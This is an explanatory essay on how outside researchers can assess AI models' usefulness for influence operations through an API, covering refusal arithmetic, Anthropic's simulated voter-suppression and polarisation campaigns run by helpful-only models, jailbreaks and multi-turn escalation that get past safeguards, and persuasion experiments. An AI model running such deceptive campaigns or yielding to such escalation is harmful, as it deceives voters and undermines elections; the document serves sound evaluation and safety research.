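# Assessing AI for influence operations through an API: what outside researchers can and cannot measure

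## What does information warfare ask of an AI system, and what does an API let outsiders see?

Information warfare is the use of information to gain an advantage over an adversary, whether or not the two sides are at war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the United States government has no official definition of the term, though military doctrine may use it for "the mobilizing of information to attain a competitive advantage". Operations range from leaflet drops and radio jamming to cyberattacks.

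Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, matter most for one part of information warfare, the influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to sway a target audience by covert or deceptive means. This definition is close to the one in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The study's definition doesn't specify whether the message is true or who spreads it, so a government that secretly tries to sway its own citizens is running an influence operation, just as a foreign government would be.

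Researchers outside the AI companies want to know how much a given model could add to an influence operation. They mostly test it through an application programming interface (API), sending text to the model on the developer's servers and reading its replies. How much they can learn this way depends on what an operation needs from a model and what they can't see through the API.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

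A foreign ministry that argues for a trade treaty on its own website is acting openly, though the Congressional Research Service's use of "propaganda" would cover it, since that includes a government's speeches and press releases. If the ministry pays a firm to make the same argument through two hundred accounts that pose as local farmers, it is running an influence operation, even if every sentence is true. Facts can serve such an operation as well as falsehoods, and sometimes better. Disinformation, which is deliberately false, is only one of the tools. Misinformation is false but not intended to deceive, like a rumour that someone passes on in good faith.

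Persuasion is any communication meant to change a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation is persuasion that works by exploiting or bypassing the person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by what happens to the target's judgment. In rational persuasion the goal is open, and the target changes her mind only if the evidence survives her scrutiny. A manipulator avoids that scrutiny, for instance by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug is persuading her, while a chatbot that tells a frightened patient that every sensible person has already decided, and that she has an hour left, is manipulating her. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception, which is deliberately causing a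 false belief, as a special case of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, and that in its most dangerous form the target does not fully realise how or why her judgment is shifting.

The covert part of an influence operation may not appear in the text. For example, someone posing as a farmer may post a fair argument with correct figures and lie only about who they are. This is a problem for a researcher who has only the text.

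Some published measurements also don't separate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a single category of "persuasion and manipulation", whose definition covers shifts in the opinions of other AI models as well as of people. It counts a significant opinion shift as success. In its attitude-reversal experiment, six models succeeded at rates between 82.2% and 98.8%. A reader cannot tell from those figures alone whether the models argued honestly or manipulated.

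### What an API is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets them by training on general text, then adjusts them in post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it declines. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A customer's program sends in text, and the servers run the model and return the output. Filters may check both the input and the output, usually where the customer can't see them. Evaluators call this black-box access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations rely on it.

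An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. After releasing it, the developer can no longer monitor what people do with it. An API gives the developer much more control. Goldstein and colleagues describe how the developer can track usage, decide who gets access and restrict what users do with the model.

A provider's control over its API gives propagandists a reason to use other models. In its summary of the 2023 study, OpenAI expected propagandists to gravitate towards open-source alternatives even if the most advanced models stayed private or behind an API. A test of one closed model therefore covers only one of the available tools, and perhaps not the one a careful operator would pick.

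### One campaign in outline

In a hypothetical case, a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to reject a gas pipeline in a referendum, and it hires a marketing firm so that its name never appears. The firm's work has five parts.

| Stage | What the firm does | Where a model could help | What the firm needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience research | Learns which voters are undecided and what worries them | Summaries of local news and public debate, translation | Polling and other data on real voters |
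| Personas | Invents local people to speak through | Life stories and a consistent voice in the local idiom | Accounts that platforms do not remove |
| Content | Writes posts, comments and articles | Drafts in bulk, in many wordings, for different readers | A decision on what line to take |
| Distribution | Gets the material in front of voters | Little with text alone, more inside an agentic harness (software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps) | Reach, money, infrastructure |
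| Feedback | Sees what worked and adjusts | Sorting of replies, revised drafts | Data on how people responded |

Goldstein and colleagues analyse operations like this in terms of actors, behaviour and content, a framework they take from the disinformation researcher Camille François. The actor in the pipeline campaign is a government, working through a firm that uses fictitious locals as a front. Behaviour covers the techniques, such as the fake accounts and any automated engagement, and content is what the accounts post. Platforms and researchers look at all three because any one of them can be authentic while the campaign as a whole deceives. For example, real activists may use fake amplification, and a fake account may share a genuine news story.

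The study predicts changes in actors, behaviour and content. It expects cheaper text to let more actors run influence operations. In an early sign of this in 2019, a single medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, a model primitive by present standards, to a public consultation in Idaho on the Medicaid health programme. Volunteers in a follow-on survey could not tell them from comments by people. Behaviour changes because expensive tactics, such as testing messages on one platform before spreading them to others, become cheaper, and because a model can hold one-to-one conversations on a scale no firm could staff. Content changes because a model can write each post afresh in good local language, without the copied-and-pasted text or misused idioms that have often helped investigators catch campaigns.

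None of this requires a highly persuasive model. Some operations aim to activate people who already agree, or to distract an audience from an unwelcome story. For distraction, the quality of each message matters much less than the volume. One operation in support of the Tanzanian government used false copyright complaints against activists' Twitter accounts, which involved hardly any persuasion. A model's score on a persuasion test is a poor guide to its usefulness for such operations.

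According to the same study, a propagandist who relies on a language model needs a capable model to exist, reliable access to it, a way to spread what it writes, and an audience that the material affects. Tests through an API are relevant to the first two conditions but not the last two, because those depend on platforms and audiences.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Headlines about AI and propaganda often confuse four things: capability, willingness, safeguards and effect. Capability is what a model can do when it tries and nothing blocks it. Measuring it requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show its full capability. Willingness is how often a model attempts a task when asked. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop or limit misuse, and their strength is how much effort it takes to misuse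 the model despite them. Effect is the resulting change in the world, such as in what people believe, how they vote or whom they trust.

Willingness and safeguards are distinct, though they overlap because refusal training works by lowering willingness. A model may be willing to write for the pipeline campaign but still be of little use to the firm if the developer's monitoring leads to a ban on the third day.

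Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how easily the quantities blur. A researcher asks a model for 100 campaign articles and gets 12 that a propagandist could use. That share is a product:

share usable = (share of requests that pass the filters) × (share of those that the model attempts) × (share of attempts good enough to use)

A model that meets no filters and attempts every request but writes badly might score 1 × 1 × 0.12 = 0.12. Another might get the same score, 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.12, if filters stop half of the requests and the model declines three-quarters of the rest but writes superbly. The second model is far more worrying if anyone obtains a version without the safeguards. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by counting refusals, but they never see what the model would have written for the requests it declined, which may be the tasks that matter most.

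Good studies choose one quantity and measure it consistently. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) measured models' willingness to persuade. Each model talked to a simulated listener about topics that included conspiracy theories and incitement, and an automated evaluator judged whether the model was trying to persuade. Many models, both open and closed, frequently tried. The test was not designed to measure whether a human listener would have been persuaded.

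Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants, separately measuring how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed after talking to it. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a weak way to estimate a model's influence, even in the laboratory, where the researcher controls what people see.

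Effects are even harder to measure outside the laboratory. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate proxies, and often there is no comparison group. They cite a study of Twitter users in late 2017 that compared people who had interacted with accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence organisation, with people who had not. It found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Clear effects are rare, but there was one in 2016, when the same organisation used Facebook to call protesters and counter-protesters to an Islamic centre in Houston. The protests would not have happened otherwise.

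### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Two of the 2023 study's contributors later turned the question of likelihood into a procedure. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, ask about a system X and a malicious use Y in three stages:

1. Plausibility: whether anyone could get X to do Y even once.
2. Performance: how good X is at Y, and so how useful it would be to a bad actor.
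3. Observed use: whether people outside the laboratory in fact turn X to Y.

Testers usually assess plausibility by red-teaming, which means acting as an adversary and trying to get the harmful result. One success is enough, and a near miss may be enough too, since further training could close the gap. A failure is weaker evidence, because the system might still succeed with a better prompt or an added tool. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. In the pipeline case, a plausibility test might show only that the model can write an anti-pipeline comment in the voice of a local farmer.

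Performance is about whether that would be worth anything to the firm. It covers quality, reliability, cost and uplift, meaning how much better a person or group does the task with the model than without it. A model that writes fluent comments adds little if the firm's existing staff or an older tool can do the job as cheaply. Benchmarks, experiments and cost models all belong to this stage. In a field experiment described by Goldstein and Sastry, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. Musser estimated how a propagandist's savings depend on the share of usable outputs and the risk of discovery.

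Ethics limits what researchers can do at this stage. The most informative experiment would be to give a new model to the Internet Research Agency and observe how the agency uses it, but this would be unethical.

Evidence of observed use comes from developers' monitoring of their own services, open-source investigation, journalism and incident databases. Investigators want to know what the AI was used for, who used it and how often, because one person who asks once is a different problem from dozens of groups that ask routinely. This evidence is direct, but covert operators try to avoid detection, so the known cases are misleading if the operators who stay hidden differ from those who are caught. Past use may also be a poor guide to how the next model will be used.

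The first two stages mainly concern capability. The third comes closest to addressing effect, but evidence that a firm used a model doesn't show that a voter changed her mind. No stage is devoted to willingness or safeguards. Goldstein and Sastry address these by advising researchers to test several variants of a system, since a bad actor may have one without guardrails, but an ordinary API customer can test only the variants on sale.

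### Levels of access

Access to a model can go well beyond an ordinary account. The main kinds are:

- Text in and out: prompts and replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- Token probabilities: how likely the model rates each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
- Fine-tuning through the API: further training on the user's own examples, which the developer runs on its servers.
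- Helpful-only version: the model with little or no training to refuse harmful requests.
- Weights and internals: the parameters themselves, and the computations inside the model as it works.
- Usage records: the developer's logs of who sent which requests, when, and what came back.

The list is not strictly in order of depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. They class the helpful-only version as black-box because the evaluator still only sends and reads text, though with a different model. Token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data count as grey-box, and full access to the internals counts as white-box. Deeper access gives firmer results but carries a higher security risk.

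Their table of model access reasonably omits usage records, since these describe the customers rather than the model. A researcher could have all of a model's weights and still not know whether anyone had used it to run an influence campaign.

### Three places to stand

An outside researcher with an ordinary account tests the product as sold, including its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that these safeguards can hide the full extent of what the model can do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few samples for a statistically significant result. The researcher can still design her own tests and recruit her own human subjects, but she cannot see other users' exchanges with the model.

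A company that builds on another firm's API is somewhere in between. For example, a business might sell a tool for scheduling social media posts, with a writing assistant that runs on another firm's model. It sees what its customers type, and may also see what they publish, because the tool does the posting. It can't see the model's weights or other businesses' traffic. A company in this position may also take part in an influence operation itself. Goldstein and colleagues point out that influence-for-hire firms can look like legitimate marketing agencies, which will probably get access to models because they have honest uses for them. The firm in the pipeline campaign could be an API customer of this kind.

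The developer has the fullest view of the model. It can run the helpful-only version, study the internals and monitor calls to its API, but it does not see how the outputs are used. A customer who asks for forty short comments against a pipeline, each in a different voice, could be running an influence operation, writing a novel or testing survey questions. Goldstein and Sastry concede that a single output often does not reveal its purpose, and that an observer would need to know where the text went and whom it affected. Social media companies hold most of that knowledge. They see the accounts and the posts, but without an AI developer's help they have difficulty telling whether a language model wrote the posts. If the customer instead runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, no developer has a log to check.

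## Why does a refusal not show what a model can do?

A well-guarded model often declines when an outside researcher asks it to help with an influence operation. This is evidence about the model's willingness and the developer's safeguards, but it doesn't show how good the work would have been. Even if the model declines every time, the refusals are not evidence of low capability.

### Two rates in one result

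In the example of the 100 campaign articles, the usable share depended on filters, the model's willingness and the quality of its attempts. Filters and willingness together set a single rate of compliance, so the formula shortens to:

observed success = c × q

Here c is the compliance rate, the share of requests that end in an attempt, and q is the success rate among those attempts. A researcher who counts refusals can estimate c and divide the overall success rate by it to get q. This works well when c is large. When c is zero, the division is zero by zero and q can't be estimated. When c is slightly above zero, the estimate of q depends on a handful of attempts.

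The likelihood of the data makes the same point more exactly. Say the researcher sends n independent requests of the same kind, the model attempts a of them, and s of the attempts succeed. The probability of that result is proportional to

c^a × (1 − c)^(n − a) × q^s × (1 − q)^(a − s)

If the model refuses everything, a and s are both zero, and the expression reduces to (1 − c)^n. This does not contain the rate q, so every value of q fits the data equally well. The researcher should therefore not change her beliefs about the model's skill after the test, unless she has a separate reason to think that skill and refusal are correlated.

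In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 24 times to run the pipeline campaign inside a simulation, and it refuses every time. The chance of 24 refusals is (1 − c)^24, which falls below 5% once c exceeds about 11.7%, so she can say with 95% confidence that c is below about 12%. She can say nothing about q, because the 24 refusals would look the same whether the model would have botched every attempt or run the campaign flawlessly.

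Even the bound on c is loose enough that repeated attempts could succeed. If the true rate were 10%, a run of 24 refusals would happen about 8% of the time, and an operator who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

More requests tighten the bound on c. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report of test results published with the model, states that the model declined all 300 harmful election-related requests in a set sent through the API. By the same arithmetic, c for requests like those is below about 1%. That is a strong result about willingness, but q is still as unknown as it was after 24 refusals.

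A few accepted requests also show little about what the model can do. If the model attempts one request and succeeds, the result is compatible at 95% confidence with any success rate q above 5%. Estimating q, the model's success rate when it attempts a request, to within ten percentage points takes up to about 96 attempts. At a compliance rate of 1%, the researcher would need to send about 9,600 harmful requests to get that many, and the developer might well ban her account first.

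### The requests that get through

Even a researcher who can send many requests would still have trouble measuring what a model can do, because the requests it accepts are not a random sample of the requests that matter. Models tend to accept the ones that look innocent. Suppose half of a researcher's requests ask for a single comment on the cost of a pipeline and half ask the model to manage a whole network of fake locals. The model attempts 40% of the first kind and none of the second. If it attempted every request, it would succeed at 90% of the comments and 30% of the networks, so q, its success rate across both kinds, is 60%. But the researcher observes only comments and records 90%.

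The size of the error has an exact form. If c and q vary from request to request, then

observed q − true q = Cov(c, q) / mean of c

where Cov(c, q) is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rates rise and fall together. In the example the covariance is 0.06 and the mean of c is 0.2, which gives the error of 30 percentage points. The error vanishes only if compliance is unrelated to skill, and there is little reason to expect that. It can also run the other way. A model might accept a difficult request and refuse an easy one that happens to contain an alarming word, in which case the researcher would underestimate q. She can't find out the direction from the accepted requests alone, since the covariance depends on how well the model would have handled the requests it refused.

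Sorting responses into refusals and attempts is a simplification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes cases from its election tests that are hard to classify. When asked for a scene in a novel that involved a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the words of the call, because they would have worked just as well outside the novel. A researcher who scored this as an attempt would record poor work from a model that had deliberately withheld the useful part. In another conversation, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but while doing so it described how someone could put such a list together, which a count of refusals would miss.

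### Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns

The direct way to learn q is to raise c, which a developer can do by testing a helpful-only version of its own model. Anthropic did this for Opus 5 in July 2026, with a test that covers an entire influence operation.

The test places the model in an agentic harness connected to several simulated social media platforms. The model has tools for obtaining accounts, posting and tracking how posts perform, and must run a campaign over several simulated weeks. The simulation includes account bans and rate limits modelled on those of real platforms, so the model has to adapt to keep the campaign going. In the first of two scenarios, voter suppression, the operator wants to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through astroturfing, meaning fake grass-roots activity. In the second, domestic polarisation, the operator wants to find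 divisions between groups in a population and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture.

Each scenario has three difficulty tiers, which differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. The model runs eight times at each tier, or 24 times per scenario. Each run is scored out of 32 points, and Anthropic reports the median score of the eight runs at the highest tier.

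Helpful-only Opus 5 scored 23.5 for voter suppression and 26.0 for polarisation. The fully trained version refused to engage with either scenario. The table adds the comparison models, results from an earlier design of the test and a later result on the newer design. All its figures are for helpful-only versions.

| Design and unit | Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
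| April 2026: average share of 70 success criteria met | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| July 2026: median score out of 32 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| July design, reported in September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

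An outsider with an ordinary account would have seen none of the July differences. All four fully trained models refused, so they would all have scored about zero, although their helpful-only versions ranged from 18.5 to 24.0 on voter suppression. A half-point gap between neighbouring models means little when each score is a median of eight runs, but the gap of about five points between Sonnet 5 and the leaders is harder to dismiss as chance.

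On the benchmark of 300 harmful election requests, the refusal rate through the API was 100% for Opus 5 and 99.67% for Mythos 5.1, a difference of one request. Between the July and September system cards, which came out less than six weeks apart, the best voter suppression score in the simulation rose from 24.0 to 29.5. Anyone who followed only the refusal rates would have seen almost no change, though the comparison is loose because the benchmark and the simulation use different tasks.

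In the spring, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported results from the first version of the test, as the average share of 70 success criteria that each model completed per scenario. Mythos Preview did best, completing 42.1% in the polarisation scenario and 59.5% in the other. Anthropic judged that it still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and had particular trouble managing personas and networks without help. Independent evaluators' results were consistent with this. The fully trained versions completed close to 0% because they generally refused from the start. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published the same month, reported that without safeguards only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Mythos Preview's average across the two scenarios was above half, at 50.8%, but its polarisation score was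 not.

The July score of 23.5 out of 32 can't be compared directly with April's 59.5%, because Anthropic redesigned the test in between. It made the simulated environment more realistic, with more steps to set up an account, replies that the model can read and, in some runs, an order from the operator that changes the campaign's goal halfway through. The new tiers vary the size of the operation, whereas earlier versions varied how strongly the platforms resisted. Anthropic also increased the number of runs from three to eight and changed the scoring rubric. The April figures are averages, while the July figures are medians at the hardest tier only. None of the three models in the April results appears in the July table, so a reader can't use one of them to convert between the scales. Converting 23.5 out of 32 to 73% gives an apparent rise of 14 points, but the real improvement could be larger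 if the new environment is harder, or smaller if points are easier to earn under the new rubric.

Comparisons within the new design are fair. The September result caused difficulty there for a different reason. Anthropic has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must run deceptive operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and shift a person's beliefs over a long period without the person noticing.

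Helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test had become saturated, meaning the model scored at or near the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish a model that barely meets the threshold from one that far exceeds it. Second, Claude simulated the campaign's targets. The definition of Tier 2 includes whether people would come to trust the model or keep a new belief afterwards, and simulated users can't establish that. Simulations by outside researchers have the same weakness.

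Both reasons are sound, but they also weaken the reassuring conclusion drawn from the July scores, that Opus 5 was well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation, because the July targets were simulated too. If simulated users are too weak a basis for saying that a model has crossed the threshold, they are also a weak basis for saying how far below it another model is. Readers also have to take the link between score and threshold largely on trust, because the published results don't include the scoring rubric.

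A helpful-only score is far more informative than a column of zeros from a model that refuses, but it also has limits as an estimate of q. Anthropic describes the version used in the campaign test as having "reduced harmlessness training", so it may still hold back occasionally. If it does, the score is still a product of compliance and skill, with c close to one. Better elicitation might also raise the score. The score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do in this environment.

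### What API tests measure well

A researcher with an ordinary account can measure c. This is worth doing because willingness differs between models and changes with the request, and developers shouldn't be the only ones to check it.

*Large Language Models Can Consistently Generate High-Quality Content for Election Disinformation Operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced DisElect, a dataset of 2,200 malicious prompts and 50 benign ones set in British local politics, and used it to test 13 models. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused malicious prompts also refused benign ones about elections, and they were more likely to refuse when the request called for a right-wing perspective. These models would have looked safe from their refusal rates alone, but the benign prompts showed that some of the refusals were a response to the subject of elections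 in general.

DisElect also shows that when c is high, an outside team can measure both compliance and one aspect of quality without special access. Because so many of the models complied, Williams and colleagues had plenty of text to judge, and they ran experiments in which 2,340 people tried to tell it from human writing. For almost all of the models released since 2022, people failed more than half of the time to identify the text as a machine's. Those models are long out of date, and the same method applied to Opus 5 would have stopped after the first stage for lack of text to judge.

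The Attempt to Persuade Eval, published by Kowal and colleagues in 2025, uses an automated judge to look for attempts to persuade a simulated listener. It avoids the problem by leaving q out, so a clumsy argument for a conspiracy theory counts the same as a brilliant one. The test therefore measures only willingness, and researchers can run it through an API. Kowal and colleagues also found that jailbreaks, inputs designed to get round a model's training, could increase willingness. A low c therefore applies only to the conditions tested, and an adversary will look for other conditions.

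Longer conversations are one such condition. On the election tests through the API, Opus 5 declined all 300 single requests but responded appropriately in only 91% of 120 simulated conversations, give or take four points. These conversations cover twelve scenarios in which a simulated user escalates step by step. In April, Anthropic reported 90% for Sonnet 4.6 and 94% for Opus 4.7 on multi-turn tests modelled on influence operations. So in about one conversation in ten, the model wrote something Anthropic considers inappropriate. The percentage doesn't measure q, so it doesn't show how useful that material would be to a propagandist.

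API tests can also expose safeguard failures, and a single harmful output is enough to prove one. *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report by Toluse Olorunnipa of the Atlantic, which says election-security researchers found such failures before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Given sample prompts designed to create misinformation, several chatbots produced realistic photographs of election fraud that never happened. They also made fraudulent government documents and deepfake videos of officials that seemed to support election conspiracy theories.

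These failures don't contradict the high refusal rates on text. Opus 5 outputs only text, so its results don't show how tools that make pictures and video behave. The failures are also reported without rates for individual chatbots, so the rate for any one of them could be 5% or 95%. The evidence shows that safeguards failed, but it can't be used to rank the developers or judge whether an operator could rely on the tools.

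Most of the other tests before the midterms measured accuracy, which is easy to confuse with resistance to misuse. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked popular chatbots questions built on false narratives. When they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions from real voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October, and 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods,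 AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but nobody has asked it to deceive, so its error rate is neither c nor q for an influence operation. One of AFP's examples does connect chatbot errors to a possible influence operation. The disinformation monitor NewsGuard found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate, and the allegation bore the marks of a Russian campaign. If it was one, the campaign benefited from the chatbots without needing their compliance, since the false story only had to be on the web when a voter asked. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the chatbots cited the fact-checkers, so results for a hosted product can go out of date within days.

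The voter study also led to a dispute about whether an API test covers the product people use. An Anthropic spokesman told NPR that some of Claude's main safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of their work through the API. The researchers replied that they had compared answers from the API and the web interface and found them similar. Anthropic's own figures on election misuse are closer to the researchers' view. In the multi-turn test, Opus 5 scored 91% both through the API and on the Claude website, while Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on the website and Opus 4.8 slightly better, all within the margins of error. But Anthropic reports that the website's system prompt, a standing set of instructions included in every conversation, made the model handle harmful requests in general more safely, so researchers who want to make claims about the website have to test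 it directly.

### Is the product on sale all that matters?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that q is only of academic interest, because nobody outside the company can use helpful-only Opus 5. On this view, the model that customers can use refuses to run influence campaigns, so testing that model measures the actual risk.

The reply is right about people who use the API today. An election official who wants to know whether this month's version of a chatbot will write fake local news needs c × q measured on that chatbot with its safeguards on. A helpful-only score would overstate the danger. Outside tests of the product are the best independent evidence of what it will do, and they don't require the developer's cooperation.

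c is much easier to change than q. Safeguards can fail under pressure, as they did in the jailbreak tests and the longer conversations, and the harm then depends on what the model is able to produce. If safeguards fail on 1% of requests, the refusal rate is the same whether the model writes unusable propaganda or can run the whole pipeline campaign.

Developers also change safeguards on purpose. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, and the difference is that Anthropic relaxes certain safeguards in Mythos for vetted customers in biology and, soon, cybersecurity. The company made no such exception for influence operations, but the pair shows that a developer can sell one model with two different compliance rates and switch between them without new training. A test of today's product is therefore weak evidence of how a version with looser rules would respond next year.

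In other cases there are no safeguards to test. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's filters and account bans, and can train away its refusals. Anyone can legally do the same with an open-weight model. Then c is close to one, and the model's usefulness to an operator depends almost entirely on q.

The reply also works only if the safeguards are strong enough, and how strong they need to be depends on q. A developer might reasonably accept safeguards that fail in one conversation in ten if the model adds nothing to what a marketing firm can already do, but the same failure rate would be alarming if the model could replace the firm. Someone who knows only that the model refuses can't tell which case applies.

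## How well can persuasion be measured through an API?

Refusals are much less of an obstacle when the task is to argue one side of an ordinary political question. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments in which seven hosted models tried to change Americans' minds about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The models complied in every conversation in the first experiment and in all but one conversation in the second, in which Claude would only discuss both sides. Because the compliance rate, c, is so close to one, an outside team can measure how good the persuasion is by its effect on people.

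### The standard experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can turn people against the gas pipeline. She would usually proceed like this:

1. She recruits paid participants from an online panel and asks how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that the pipeline should go ahead.
2. Software assigns each participant to a group at random. One group chats with the model, which has instructions to argue against the pipeline. Another reads a human's message or chats with a human. A control group does something else.
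3. Everyone answers the same question again. They may also face a choice that costs them something, such as whether to give away part of their pay.
4. She estimates the average effect by comparing the groups.
5. Weeks or months later, she contacts the participants again to see whether the effect has lasted.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so chance and the treatment are the only explanations for a later difference between them. The control group is necessary because people often give a slightly different answer when they see a question twice, and a plain before-and-after comparison would credit the model with that drift. A common way to estimate the effect is to fit the equation

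after = a + b × before + τ × treated + error

where "treated" is 1 for people who talked to the model and 0 for the control group, and τ is the average effect in points. An average hides a lot. A τ of 5 could mean that everyone moved 5 points or that one person in ten moved 50.

The meaning of τ also depends on what the control group did. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video or a blank page. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with ChatGPT about something non-political, which cancels out any effect of merely chatting with an AI. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues gave the control group cards to flip over, with written arguments for one side. Their estimates therefore show how much more effect a conversation has than written arguments, which is a harder test. On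 health topics, the cards were written as focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive. One version of the chatbot did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, which may partly reflect how persuasive the cards were.

Dropouts can undo the randomisation if one group loses more people, or different people, than another. In the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after being matched with a partner but before the final question, and in two of the experiments the rate differed between groups. The AI still had an advantage over humans when the researchers allowed for the most these dropouts could have distorted the results.

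### Sample size and the ranking of models

To detect a true difference of δ points between two groups, the researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With an assumed σ of 28 on the 100-point scale, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 1,370 people per group. Detecting a 1-point difference between two models takes about 12,300 per group, because a difference one-third as large requires nine times as many people.

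Four models would then need about 49,200 conversations. If each lasts 14 minutes and participants earn £12 an hour, close to the figures in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, pay alone would come to about £138,000. Adjusting for participants' answers before the conversation would cut the required number by 64%, to about 4,430 per group, if those answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the answers afterwards.

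With fewer people, a study can easily rank models in the wrong order. If one model is truly 1 point more persuasive than another and each talks to 1,000 people, the less persuasive model will score higher about 21% of the time without the adjustment. Testing more models also adds more pairs to compare, from six with four models to 21 with seven, so some apparent gaps will be due to luck.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as the panel, their schedule and their budget allowed, rather than calculating a sample size in advance. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders. This was enough to establish gaps of 4 or 5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, but not to settle whether coaching had improved a group of debaters. The debaters' estimated gain was 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

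In two experiments with 19,145 participants in total, Chen and colleagues report a stable ranking, with Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle and Grok last. Their main outcome is the share of people who support a policy, so their effects, in percentage points, can't be compared with shifts on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, on the minimum wage, the effects were 16.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4, each with a standard error of 1.4. The standard error of the gap between any two models is at most about 2 points. Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is hard to attribute to chance, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 and GPT-5's 0.9-point lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance, so the evidence is weaker for the full order than for the top and bottom.

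The measured effect also depends on the prompt. Half of the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade. The other half had an instruction to rely on information, which an earlier study, "The levers of political persuasion", had found most effective. The table shows the effects in the second experiment, in percentage points, averaged over both issues and both sides of each.

| Model | Information prompt | Plain prompt | Both prompts |
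|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |

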